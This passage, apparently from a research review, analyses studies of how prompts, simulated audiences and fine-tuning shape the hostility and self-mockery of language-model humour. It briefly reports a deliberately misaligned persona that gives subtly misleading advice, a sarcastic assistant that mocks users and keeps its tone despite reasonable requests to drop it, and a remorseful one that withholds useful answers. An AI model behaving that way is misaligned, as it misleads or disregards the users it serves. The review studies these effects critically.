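That may be true of these setups, which the researchers picked for their stereotyped punchlines, but it does not follow for jokes in general. The instruction was also vague, since "offensive" could mean slurs, insults, swearing or sad subjects. A model that avoided group stereotypes but kept a joke about death may have followed the instruction as a reasonable person would understand it. A developer who wants less hostility could test narrower instructions, such as "do not make any person the butt of the joke", which the study did not try.

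The main experiment used six open models released between July 2024 and March 2025, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Larger and newer models follow detailed instructions better, and may respond more to both the comedian's name and the prohibition.

### Requests for attacks

A comedian's name leaves the model to infer what it should do, but a user can also ask directly for a roast, as many people have asked Grok. *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ordinary people on three tasks, one of which was to write a roast joke. The writer had to imagine, for instance, that a friend had cooked a disgusting meal, and then finish a sentence about how bad it was, honestly and humorously. That joke targets the meal and, indirectly, the cook. The study compared how funny the jokes were, so it offers little evidence about whether a developer can make a model more or less cruel.

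Kim and colleagues asked for attacks much more bluntly. They used one template to request a joke that "attacks" the target for being stupid, and another to request a one-liner mocking someone's appearance. They counted refusals but did not rate how hostile the resulting jokes were, so a low refusal rate does not show that a model writes harsh material. In one published reply to the request about stupidity, the model complied with an old, mild joke that would work as well about anyone, in which a White man stares at a can of orange juice for hours because the label reads "concentrate".

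The models also differed in how they refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused outright in 86.7% of its refusals, while DeepSeek suggested a different direction in 72.9% of its own. A user whose request for a cruel joke is refused may thus be steered toward a gentler one by DeepSeek but will usually get no joke from Claude. A study that drops refusals before rating hostility will compare different sets of requests for the two models.

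### Prompts that turn the joke on the speaker

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing self-directed and outward-directed humour. Ajayi and Mitra wanted to collect funny jokes for training a small model. They wrote six persona prompts and gave them to two models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5-32B, together with 1,200 news headlines and word pairs. Each prompt named a comedian or a type and described a comic technique.

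The "Neurotic" was an overthinker in the style of George Costanza from *Seinfeld* and was told to worry about a tiny detail that nobody else had noticed. Its safety rule was that "anxiety comedy is always self-directed". The "Cynic", in the style of Ricky Gervais, was told to be savage about institutions and human nature but not about identity groups. The other four personas were an observer of everyday life, a punster, an optimist and an absurdist.

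For every headline or word pair, a model judge compared the 24 resulting jokes two at a time and picked the funnier one. The Neurotic's jokes won 63.4% of their comparisons, the Absurdist's 55.8% and the Cynic's 55.2%. The punster's jokes won the fewest, at 34.9%. A joke by the Neurotic ranked in the top three for 26.6% of the prompts, and one by the Cynic for 15.9%.

The prompts differed in too many ways to show that self-mockery is funnier than attack. The Neurotic prompt required an absurdly specific worry that readers would recognise, and such details may help any joke. It is also doubtful that the judge's choices reflect what people find funny. In a later part of the project, three students each chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. The judge matched the students' majority on 58.3%, compared with about 50% expected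 by chance.

The published examples show more clearly how the prompts changed the jokes. All six personas received the headline that the actor Denzel Washington no longer watches films. The Neurotic compares the news to a barista who doesn't drink coffee, then decides that "my entire identity is a foam-art mistake", which makes the joke about the narrator rather than Washington. The Cynic has Washington using his discs as coasters, but the main target is Hollywood and its endless franchises.

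The harshest words about Washington come from the Observer, whose prompt contains no instruction to be savage. The Observer tells him that he can't abandon the thing that pays for his "14-acre moisturized existence". The Cynic's instructions to attack systems seem to have moved the insult away from the person, at least in this example. A prompt for a savage comedian may therefore produce a joke that is less harsh on the person in the headline than a prompt for a gentle comedian would. One headline cannot establish how often this happens, and although Ajayi and Mitra generated about 28,800 jokes, they had them rated only for funniness.

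The narrator in the Neurotic's joke is also invented, so the self-mockery exposes nothing about the model.

### Self-mockery as a safety rule

Some developers ask for self-deprecation because it is unlikely to hurt anyone. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a joke-writing competition for language models. The entry's system prompt tells the model to avoid targeting people or groups and to "prefer self-deprecation or harmless objects/systems". A model can follow this rule without mocking itself, for example by joking about a toaster. The prompt also forbids the phrase "As an AI" in the final joke, which pushes any self-mockery toward an invented human speaker.

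Huang and colleagues used self-deprecation for the same purpose in their AI comedian. They took the idea from interviews with five performers, two of whom recommended it as a way to avoid offending the audience. One explained that people enjoy feeling slightly above the comedian, which is the idea behind superiority theory. The researchers describe systematic research on AI systems that joke about themselves as "virtually nonexistent".

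Both designs assume that a joke is less hostile overall when the speaker is its target, which is plausible for an uninvolved listener. But the assumption doesn't cover how severe the self-mockery becomes, and neither prompt limits it. A model that follows the rule could write a harmless line about its bad spelling or a bleak one about being worthless, and a toxicity filter tuned to attacks on social groups might pass both.

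None of the experiments with comedian personas, requested attacks or neurotic narrators scored self-exposure, though a test would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could give a model one premise and ask for jokes in which the speaker admits to a trivial, embarrassing or serious fault. People who had not seen the prompts would then rate each joke for target, hostility and self-exposure. To write the prompts, the researchers could use the method for building chatbot personalities described in *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026). They would name the trait, list adjectives for it, and have a model expand these into a short description of a person with that trait.

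A humour questionnaire that the model fills in about itself might not measure its jokes at all, though it would be cheaper than recruiting raters. Dregger and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models answered questions about their own personalities consistently, but the answers generally failed to predict how human observers rated the models' behaviour.

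## Simulated comedy audiences: what feedback among agents changes

*Multi-Agent Comedy Club* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had human raters score 500 stand-up monologues for both aggression and self-mockery, which none of the prompting experiments did. The study tested whether comments from a simulated audience would improve the writing, so simulated comedians wrote half of the monologues with access to these comments and half without. The raters preferred the monologues written with comments, but also found them more aggressive and more self-defeating.

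### How a comment reaches the next monologue

The club has 35 agents: five performers, three critics, 26 audience members and a host. Each is a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a fixed character description. The host announces a topic, and each performer writes one monologue about it, without revision. The researchers used 50 topics and collected 250 monologues of about 1,200 words each.

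After the performances, the critics write reviews and the audience members post reactions. A free discussion follows, in which every agent except the host repeatedly rates its willingness to speak from 0 to 1. At each step, up to five agents with scores of at least 0.7 post a message. The discussion ends after 150 messages or after 15 consecutive steps without a message.

The system then selects the comments that it classes as most informative, such as explicit advice, recurring complaints and short summaries of a thread. It stores each comment with its round number, an importance score and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the comment's meaning. Before a performer writes about the next topic, the system combines that topic with the performer's character description and computes an embedding for the combination. It then ranks every stored comment m:

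Score(m) = λ cos(q, v) + (1 − λ)π + γ Recency

Here q is the embedding of the performer's query and v is the embedding of the comment, so cos(q, v) measures how close the two are in meaning. The importance score is π, Recency favours newer comments, and λ and γ are the weights.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.1. A comment with a similarity of 0.8, an importance of 0.3 and a recency of 0.5 scores 0.56 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.70. An equally recent comment with a similarity of 0.6 but an importance of 0.9 scores 0.42 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.74. A complaint that the system rates as important can therefore outrank a remark that is closer to the new topic.

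The 30 highest-scoring comments go into the performer's prompt, up to 1,600 tokens (around 1,200 words), so the feedback can be as long as the monologue. The model's weights do not change. For comparison, the researchers had the same performers cover the same 50 topics without any discussion, which left the memory empty.

### What five raters thought of the results

Five people read each pair of monologues in random order, without knowing which one came from the club with discussion. The majority preferred the discussion version in 189 of the 250 pairs (75.6%), but the raters often disagreed. They were unanimous on only 73 pairs and split three to two on 118. The discussion version received 70.1% of individual votes. Hong and colleagues call the raters experts but describe them only as proficient in English and familiar with the rating criteria.

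The raters also scored every monologue on 15 scales from 1 to 5, including one for each humour style.

| Scale | Without discussion | With discussion | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.26 | 2.69 | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Self-defeating | 1.93 | 2.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Affiliative | 2.51 | 2.59 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Self-enhancing | 1.85 | 1.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
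| Amusement | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.59 |

The monologues scored highest for affiliative humour without discussion and for aggressive humour with it. The change was still moderate, since 2 on these scales means "slightly" and 3 means "somewhat". The two friendly styles barely rose, so the pattern is hard to explain by any tendency people have to score a text they enjoy higher on everything.

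Each style had only one item, with a one-line definition, instead of the questionnaire's usual eight. The definition of aggressive humour was humour that enhances the self at the expense of others. A monologue could score higher on this item because it mocked a colleague instead of an email program, or because it mocked the same colleague more harshly, so the item can't separate a change of target from a change in hostility.

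The self-defeating item has a similar problem. It is defined as humour that enhances relationships at the speaker's expense, which covers both mild and severe self-mockery, so the increase of 0.25 could reflect either.

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues mention only "occasional increases in aggressive humor", which is hard to reconcile with an average rise of 0.42 and a confidence interval far from zero. A widespread, modest increase is more plausible. If only one pair in ten had changed, those pairs would have had to rise by an average of 4.2 points, more than a scale from 1 to 5 allows. If only a quarter had changed, they would have had to rise by an average of about 1.7 points. Hong and colleagues kept the word "occasional" in the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026.

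### HarmShift

To summarise the change in style, the researchers defined a measure called HarmShift. It takes the average change in the two styles that psychologists consider harmful and subtracts the average change in the two benign ones. They calculated it for each pair, but the average over all pairs follows directly from the table:

HarmShift = (0.42 + 0.25)/2 − (0.08 + 0.05)/2 = 0.335 − 0.065 = 0.27

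A positive number means the humour moved toward the harmful styles overall, even if the benign styles also became stronger. Without the subtraction, a monologue with more jokes of every kind would look more harmful.

However, the subtraction can hide a real increase in hostility. If the aggressive and affiliative scores both rise by half a point, HarmShift stays at zero, even though the extra friendliness elsewhere doesn't help the target of the jokes. HarmShift also combines attacks on others with attacks on oneself, so a developer who wants a self-mocking comedian that never insults the audience would need to look at the four changes separately.

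### Did the better monologues also become harsher?

Hong and colleagues then asked whether the pairs that improved most also shifted most toward harmful humour. They gave each pair a benefit score, which combines the changes in amusement, craft and social response with the raters' preference. Craft covers qualities such as clear intent and economical language, and social response covers those such as memorability and willingness to share the text. They also gave each pair a safety score, which falls when HarmShift rises or when readers feel more pressure to make a moral judgment.

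The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.046 (p = 0.47). This does not show that the discussion was harmless. Both scores measure how far each pair is from the average of all 250 pairs, so the correlation does not reflect the overall rise in aggression. If discussion had made every monologue more aggressive by the same amount, the correlation would not have changed.

The safety score is also noisy, because half of it depends on the change in moral pressure, which the raters hardly agreed about. Their reliability on it was 0.13, where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Reliability was 0.55 for the four humour styles together and 0.69 for craft. A score this noisy could fail to show a trade-off between benefit and safety even if one existed.

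Both benefit and safety were above average in 57 of the pairs (22.8%). If the two scores were unrelated and each split the pairs evenly, about 25% would be expected by chance, so the figure adds little information beyond the correlation. It also doesn't measure how many monologues improved without becoming harsher. The average HarmShift was 0.27, so a pair with a HarmShift of 0.10 counts as better than average on that part of the safety score even though its humour moved toward the harmful styles.

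Craft is more clearly linked to aggression alone. The pairs whose craft improved most also tended to become more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.289. The tendency is modest and has many exceptions, but a developer who kept only the best-written monologues would probably end up with a somewhat more hostile collection, as with the joke endings in *Engagement Undermines Safety*.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for this. In an appendix, they suggest that the discussion led performers to commit to one premise early, escalate it and end decisively. That structure makes a monologue clearer and any attack in it more noticeable. They also suggest that edgy material provokes more distinctive comments, which could then influence later rounds.

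These explanations have different consequences for developers. If sharper structure makes existing hostility more visible, even a kind audience could raise the aggression score by giving good advice about punchlines. If the memory favours comments about edgy jokes, a developer could reduce the effect by changing which comments the system stores. Counting the retrieved comments that praise or request an attack would help to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers promised to release the event logs, which should make this possible.

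### Who asked for an edge?

Much in the character descriptions encourages sharp humour. Among the performers, Emma is known for dark humour and challenges social taboos, Leo wants audiences to "laugh in anger", and Richard satirises corporate life with humour that is "as precise as it is merciless". Alice turns her former tech job into ironic, disillusioned comedy. Even Max, whose material is light and commercial, uses gender debates and social tensions to get laughs.

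The performers had the same descriptions in both runs, so their characters alone can't explain the difference between the runs. The critics and audience members had an influence only in the run with discussion. Luna, a critic, supports performers who push boundaries, even at the risk of alienating mainstream audiences. Clara, a gentler critic, likes topical conflict because it engages people. In the audience, Theo enjoys extreme dark humour and thinks comedy should shock, and Ryan finds gender stereotypes funny.

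By contrast, Mia, a schoolteacher, and Margaret, a retired nurse, prefer warm humour, and Jimmy, a programmer, dislikes crude or very offensive material. The researchers gave two of the three critics a taste for provocation or conflict, though they did not instruct the audience as a whole to demand crueler jokes. Three critics like Mia might have changed the monologues in a different way and would have been a useful comparison.

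The memory system may have strengthened the performers' existing tendencies. It searches for comments using the performer's character description, so a search for Emma is likely to favour comments that mention dark humour or taboos. However, the average HarmShift did not differ reliably among the five performers. With only 50 pairs for each performer, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

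None of the 35 descriptions includes a request for self-mockery, so the rise in self-defeating humour is harder to attribute to the characters than the rise in aggression. Audience members who like relatable humour about work and money may have encouraged performers to write about a struggling narrator.

The published examples show how mild the changes could be. In a monologue about office birthdays from the run without discussion, the narrator teases a colleague who forgot to sign the card: "Yeah, Steve, we know you signed it with a pencil." In the version with discussion, a colleague calls the vanilla cake life-changing, and the narrator replies, "It's cake from aisle six, Brenda," then wishes the party had bonded everyone in "mutual silence". Both versions target colleagues. The second becomes more hostile when it dismisses the whole gathering, though few people would call it cruel.

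An example about phone notifications shows a larger change in self-exposure. Without discussion, the narrator is "one latte closer to financial ruin". With discussion, the narrator has almost no savings and hopes to survive the week "without selling a kidney". In the same passage, the narrator attacks a landlord who raises the rent and ignores requests for repairs, so one monologue could raise both the aggressive and self-defeating scores.

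### What caused the change?

Hong and colleagues argue that the accumulated feedback caused the improvement, because the two runs used the same model, topics and performers. The discussion probably did change the writing, but the design doesn't show which part of the discussion mattered, whether another run would give the same result, or whether the effect depends on the model.

The performers with feedback received up to 1,600 tokens of lively, opinionated talk about comedy, while the others received nothing. Any such text might make a model write more informally or more pointedly, even if the comments had nothing to do with the performer's work. A control group could have received comments about another performer's monologues, with the names changed, or a passage of similar length about gardening. If the comments about another performer had worked just as well, the benefit would have come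 from reading talk about comedy rather than from learning what an audience liked.

Performers may also have learned from the comments which jokes had already been told. Someone who reads "enough jokes about Steve and the donuts" can avoid repeating them. The comparison run had no memory of any kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of knowing what came before. Giving performers short summaries of earlier monologues, without opinions, would separate the two.

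The researchers also ran the club only once with discussion and once without. The 250 pairs are not independent, because all the later monologues in the discussion run drew on one shared memory. If a critic in round three advised performers to name an annoying colleague, and the system kept retrieving that advice, that one remark might make dozens of monologues more aggressive. A second run might never produce it. The confidence intervals are calculated as if the pairs were independent, so they show how precisely the raters measured this run but not how much the result would vary across repeated runs.

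The first round could serve as a simple check on the design. The memory is still empty in both runs, so the performers receive no stored feedback and the monologues should differ only by chance. If feedback causes the change, the gap should appear in later rounds. Hong and colleagues report that the advantages in craft and social response were mostly positive across the 50 rounds. Five first-round pairs would be too few for a firm test, but several short runs would provide enough pairs.

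Finally, the same small model played every character in the club. Critics and performers may therefore share habits, so a critic might praise the sort of joke that the performer would write anyway. Larger models released since then might follow the critics' advice more closely, or might already write well enough that the advice adds little. Replacing the simulated critics with people would be another test. According to George Mason University's *Why did the AI agent cross the road?*, Hong and her supervisor plan to bring human participants into the system.

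### Other systems that write comedy in teams

Other researchers have built teams of agents that write comedy, but they have mostly measured quality rather than style. *OpenMic* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-agent system for Chinese stand-up, built as a course assignment. One agent profiles the audience and lists subjects and wording to avoid. Others plan the routine, write it and add pauses and emphasis. A quality controller then checks the script, including for safety, and either approves it or sends it back with instructions.

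This design includes a check on offensive material that the comedy club lacked, so its feedback might make jokes milder with each revision. Wu and colleagues did not test that. They had a Grok model score the scripts for character, humour, reactivity, narrative and coherence, but not for hostility or self-mockery. Their results table compares only temperature settings, which control how random the model's word choices are, so it can't show what the critic's feedback changed. The judge may also be unreliable, because its reactivity score fell from 88 to 15 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.3, while its humour score hardly changed.

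The published material from OpenMic gives some evidence about tone. In one example, the quality controller asks whether the writer is there to perform stand-up or enter a joke-copying contest. The accompanying script is partly self-deprecating. Its narrator scores 28 in physics, and his mother gulps from a mug that reads "gentle mum". A harsh critic can evidently work alongside a script with a fairly gentle target, but one example can't show how often that happens.

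In *COMIC*, Hong, Curless and colleagues (2026) used newer models to build a larger system that writes and films short comedy sketches. (This is a different Hong from the lead researcher of the comedy club.) They generated many possible critics and kept those whose preferences best matched the popularity of real sketches on five YouTube channels, rather than inventing an audience. The system then compares scripts in pairs and rewrites the losing one using the critic's comments.

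The chosen critics could tell the most popular sketches from the least popular 71.6% of the time, but from moderately popular ones only 57.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Human viewers rated the finished videos 3.45 out of 7 for funniness, compared with 2.73 for videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. They also preferred the full system, including its scripts and funniness, to a version without critics.

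Unlike in the comedy club, the critics' tastes in that comparison came from data about real viewers, so it would be a good place to test whether favouring popular comedy makes scripts more hostile. If the popular sketches contained more insults, the critics might favour insults too, and the rewritten scripts would become more aggressive than those from the version without critics. The viewers rated funniness, story and visual quality, but not aggression or self-mockery, so the question remains open.

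Extra rounds of criticism do not always improve jokes. The joke-writing entry in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* uses a planner, a writer, a self-critic and a judge. It shared first place with the organisers' Gemini 2.5 Flash baseline in all three languages of the competition. Its rating was slightly lower than the baseline's in English (1045 against 1081) and slightly higher in Spanish (1182 against 1140). The ratings measure which jokes people preferred, not whether self-criticism changed the jokes' targets or hostility.

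### Audience approval outside comedy

Evidence from politics makes it more plausible that an audience can shift tone without anyone asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write competing messages for election candidates, products and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the messages they preferred, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages.

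After training, the share of election messages with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30% for a Qwen model and from 23.0% to about 25% for a Llama model. Disinformation in the election messages also rose, from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. On social media, however, disinformation more than doubled for Qwen but fell for Llama.

El and Zou's models became more inflammatory even though the simulated voters only had to choose the message they liked better. The study did not cover jokes, however, and populist rhetoric is partly a matter of content. Because training changed the models' weights, the new tone remains without the audience. In the comedy club, the feedback exists only as text in the prompt, so a developer can undo its influence by emptying the club's memory.

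## Fine-tuning experiments: sarcastic, humorous and remorseful assistants

Fine-tuning can make a model sarcastic or apologetic from the start of every conversation, without any instruction. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning to give three small open models eleven personalities. These included a sarcastic assistant that mocks, a humorous assistant that sometimes jokes about its own imperfections, and a remorseful assistant that belittles itself without joking.

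Large AI companies shape their assistants in a similar way, which they call character training, but publish few details. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots.

### From a list of traits to pairs of replies

The method starts with a constitution, here a handwritten list of about ten sentences in which the assistant describes its own character. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The constitutions Anthropic had published earlier were mostly about the content of replies, and gave instructions for choosing the better of two replies.

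The researchers then took a general-purpose set of prompts and added about 500 per persona that were likely to bring out its traits. For each sentence of the constitution, they wrote five prompts and had a larger Llama model write 45 more. One prompt for the remorseful assistant was "I feel like you just don't understand my questions."

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, served as the teacher. It received the constitution in its system prompt and answered every prompt in character. The small model, or student, answered the same prompts without any instructions. The researchers marked the teacher's replies as preferred and the student's as rejected. They left the teacher's system prompt out of the training data, so the student learned to be sarcastic without being asked.

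### Direct preference optimisation

The researchers trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and it needs no separate model to score replies. For one pair, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

Loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

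Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability of a whole reply under the model being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1.

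At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If each reply is 100 tokens long, and training makes each token of the sarcastic reply 10% more likely and each token of the plain reply 10% less likely, the logarithms become about 9.5 and −10.5. Their difference is 20, which β scales down to 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. This pair then has much less influence on further training.

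The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even if the sarcastic reply becomes less likely, as long as the plain reply's likelihood drops more. The researchers added a term that directly rewards the teacher's reply, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

As in other preference training, the student can pick up differences that the developer did not intend, because the teacher was a different model with its own habits. The original Llama answered with a numbered list in seven of the eleven published before-and-after examples. The fully trained versions never did, although neither the sarcastic nor the remorseful constitution mentions lists. The change may suit a chatty character, but a user who wants instructions for assembling a wardrobe might prefer numbered steps.

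### Training on self-descriptions and self-conversations

In the last stage, which the researchers call introspection, the student produced its own training data. It responded to ten requests to write about itself, including a diary entry, a Wikipedia-style biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself. The researchers collected 1,000 responses to each. They also had two copies of the student hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns each, half on any subject and half with an invitation to reflect on themselves. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies gave a detailed analysis of watching paint dry.

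The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the student on all 12,000 texts. They wanted the model to fill in details of the character that ten sentences could not cover. Training the model on its own elaborations also gives the developer less control. If the student exaggerates a trait after DPO, its biographies and diary entries may exaggerate it further.

### Mocking the user and apologising to the user

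The three constitutions differ in whom they target and in how much the assistant exposes its own faults.

| Persona | A line from the constitution | Main target | Self-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | "I comfortably employ gentle mockery to poke fun at common misconceptions" | What the user says | Not requested |
| Humorous | "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously" | Situations, sometimes the user or itself | Mild |
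| Remorseful | "I make frequent self-deprecating comments about my abilities, knowledge, and usefulness" | Itself, but without jokes | High |

When asked for its favourite thing to talk about with humans, the fully trained sarcastic Llama answered "watching you try to figure out whether I'm truly enjoying myself". The version trained only with DPO mocked people who find their cats cute at four in the morning. The introspection stage seems to have shifted the mockery from people in general to the user, at least in this example. Maiya and colleagues noticed that sarcastic models in particular commented more on the conversation itself after this stage.

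Another user tells the sarcastic Llama that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The model calls this "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt", then adds that it would put on a surprised face if it had one. The reply mocks the user and, more gently, the model itself. It also sensibly objects that doctors are generally paid whether or not people get vaccinated.

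The sample from the humorous Llama is a haiku that compares its thoughts to popcorn, some sweet and some sour. The joke about a scattered mind is gentle but reveals little. Only one of the ten sentences in the humorous persona's constitution concerns the assistant's own faults, so it is hardly a test of self-deprecating humour.

The remorseful Llama is prompted to choose five historical figures for a dinner party. Its reply describes the model as "really quite unqualified to decide", lists five people, and includes several more apologies and a request to try again. Three of the guests (Leonardo da Vinci, Frida Kahlo and Albert Einstein) also appear in the original model's answer, so the choices give little support to the claim that the model is unqualified. The original answer includes a reason for each guest, while the remorseful one includes none and consists mostly of apologies.

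This persona resembles Ruch and Heintz's humourless versions of the self-defeating questionnaire items. Some readers may laugh at it as a parody of an anxious waiter, but nobody asked raters whether they found it funny. The persona shows that fine-tuning can produce extreme self-belittlement, but not whether it can produce a good self-deprecating joke.

Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing the manner of replies more than their content. Their main example supports this, since all the trained characters shown refuse, each in its own way, to help a user buy steroids. The dinner party example fits the description less well, because the user no longer gets the explanations. Some loss of content is even part of the sarcastic constitution, under which the assistant should use sarcasm to deflect nonsensical or inappropriate questions.

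### How well the characters held

To test whether a new character would fade after one reply, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation, in its usual helpful manner. The fine-tuned model then answered the request "Tell me more." Models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so an ordinary first reply pulls the fine-tuned model back toward its old tone.

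A classifier predicted which of the eleven personas had written the second reply. The researchers report its F1 score, which combines how often its predictions for a persona are right with the share of that persona's replies it identifies. A perfect score is 1. They also used a model to judge which of two replies was more coherent, one from a fully trained model and one from a model steered in another way.

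| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence wins over a prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Coherence wins over activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The F1 scores rose clearly for all three models. The lower scores come from models that had already learned the character through DPO, so the increase measures only the effect of adding introspection training. Introspection itself may not be the cause, because the fully trained models had more training overall. The DPO data also contained only single replies, while the self-conversations gave the model practice at staying in character over ten turns. Training on ten-turn conversations about cooking, in the same character, would have been a useful comparison.

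The scores are averages over all eleven personas, so the sarcastic model may have kept its tone better or worse than the remorseful one. The classifier measured only whether a persona was recognisable, so a mildly sarcastic reply and a vicious one could both count as correct. The test therefore can't show whether hostility stayed at the level the developer wanted.

The researchers also tried to make the models drop their characters by adding one of eight instructions to each prompt, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Models given their character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering kept Llama and Gemma in character better than system prompts did, but it worked poorly for Qwen. On average, the fully trained models stayed in character best.

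Maiya and colleagues treat this as a success because the character has become the model's default, not just a role. But some of the eight instructions were plain requests for a different tone, including "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A user who has just mentioned a funeral might well write something similar. An assistant that stays sarcastic ignores a reasonable instruction, yet it scores well on this test. A better test for a commercial product would reward the model for keeping its tone after an unrelated question and dropping it on request.

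Maiya and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The developer can still switch the tone off by removing the added weights, which restores the original model, but a user can't do that in the middle of a conversation.

The coherence results favour fine-tuning, but the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, so its judgements may have been biased towards replies that resembled its own. For Gemma, fine-tuning's win rate over prompting was 56.5% with a standard error of 6.2 points, which is hardly distinguishable from a tie. The researchers thought the prompted Gemma exaggerated its characters less than the other two models did.

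The prompt may have encouraged exaggeration, because it listed the entire constitution and described each model as having "a deep desire" to express its core traits. A short instruction to be dry and slightly teasing might have produced more coherent replies, but the researchers did not try one.

### Did the models lose any ability?

The abstract of *Open Character Training* states that the method has "little to no effect on general capabilities". The researchers based this on five multiple-choice benchmarks, which they ran for only three of the eleven personas: one that promotes human flourishing, a loving one, and a deliberately misaligned one that gives harmful advice. They did not run the benchmarks for the sarcastic, humorous or remorseful assistants.

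Even for the two benign personas, the results are more mixed than the abstract suggests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model ranks true answers above popular misconceptions. Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama lost 3 points with the flourishing persona, while Gemma gained slightly with both.

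Other scores rose. On WinoGrande, which tests common-sense understanding of pronouns, Qwen went from 59.5 to about 70 with both benign personas and to 67.2 with the misaligned one. Training on any of these personas is unlikely to have taught the model about pronouns. Fine-tuning may instead have changed how Qwen responds to the format of the questions, which could explain both the gains and some of the losses.

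The misaligned persona did much worse on several tests. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped from 67.4 to 53.9. Maiya and colleagues suggest the drop was deliberate, because the constitution tells the assistant to give subtly misleading information. In their view, character training reduces ability only when the traits refer to intelligence or following instructions.

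By that reasoning, they should have tested the remorseful assistant, whose constitution includes "I regularly downplay my capabilities". The sarcastic assistant is another obvious candidate, because it learns to make ironic statements that are literally false.

These benchmarks might miss the damage in any case. The researchers scored them by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model never has to write a reply. A remorseful assistant could give the right answer the highest probability and still tell a user that it knows too little to help. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to ask the questions in conversation and count the usable answers.

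Another of their experiments suggests that it is hard to change one trait without changing others. The researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A model judge then guessed the choice from the reply. Training for the flourishing and loving personas made arrogance and similar traits less common, although the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be. Training for sarcasm may likewise make an assistant less supportive. Other experiments study how training can accidentally change unrelated behaviour.

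### Jokes from a Cynic and a Neurotic as training data

According to *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025), Chen and colleagues had already used DPO in 2024 to train two models to write puns in English and Chinese. Puns often have no target, so that work has little to do with hostility.

Ajayi and Mitra used a wider range of jokes, generated with their six comic personas, including the Cynic and the Neurotic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ten jokes for each prompt that their model judge had ranked highest. The training data included the jokes but not the persona instructions. They used this model as the starting point for two more, one of which they trained with DPO on 6,000 pairs of jokes, each with one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five.

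Supervised fine-tuning raised the judge's rating of Qwen from 643 to 1128 on 400 new prompts, which means the fine-tuned model would win about 94% of direct comparisons with the untrained one. DPO brought no measurable further improvement, with a rating of 1124. A second judge rated DPO slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning, at 1138 against 1132, but this difference was also within the margin of error.

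Ajayi and Mitra conclude that good data matters more than the training method. That may be true, but their model had little left to learn from DPO. Supervised training had already covered the top ten jokes for each prompt, including every joke used as a preferred example in DPO. The DPO stage also used a learning rate 400 times smaller than the supervised stage. Maiya and colleagues unsurprisingly found a much larger effect, since they applied DPO to ordinary assistants that had not been trained on the target character.

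The third model learned from all 24 jokes for each prompt, with more weight on the better ones, and received a lower rating, 1071. The researchers attribute this to a training signal that mostly penalised weak jokes. But their formula gives every joke a positive weight, so the model still learned to imitate even the worst ones, which alone could explain the lower rating.

Supervised training and DPO tied on funniness, but the two models may still differ in style. The Neurotic wrote 27.5% of the preferred jokes in the DPO pairs and 5.5% of the rejected ones. For the Cynic, the shares were 20.9% and 11.3%, and for the punster, 5.0% and 31.1%. DPO should therefore have pushed the model toward a narrator who frets about himself and, less strongly, toward cynicism. Ajayi and Mitra did not score the trained models' jokes for target or self-exposure, so we don't know whether it did.

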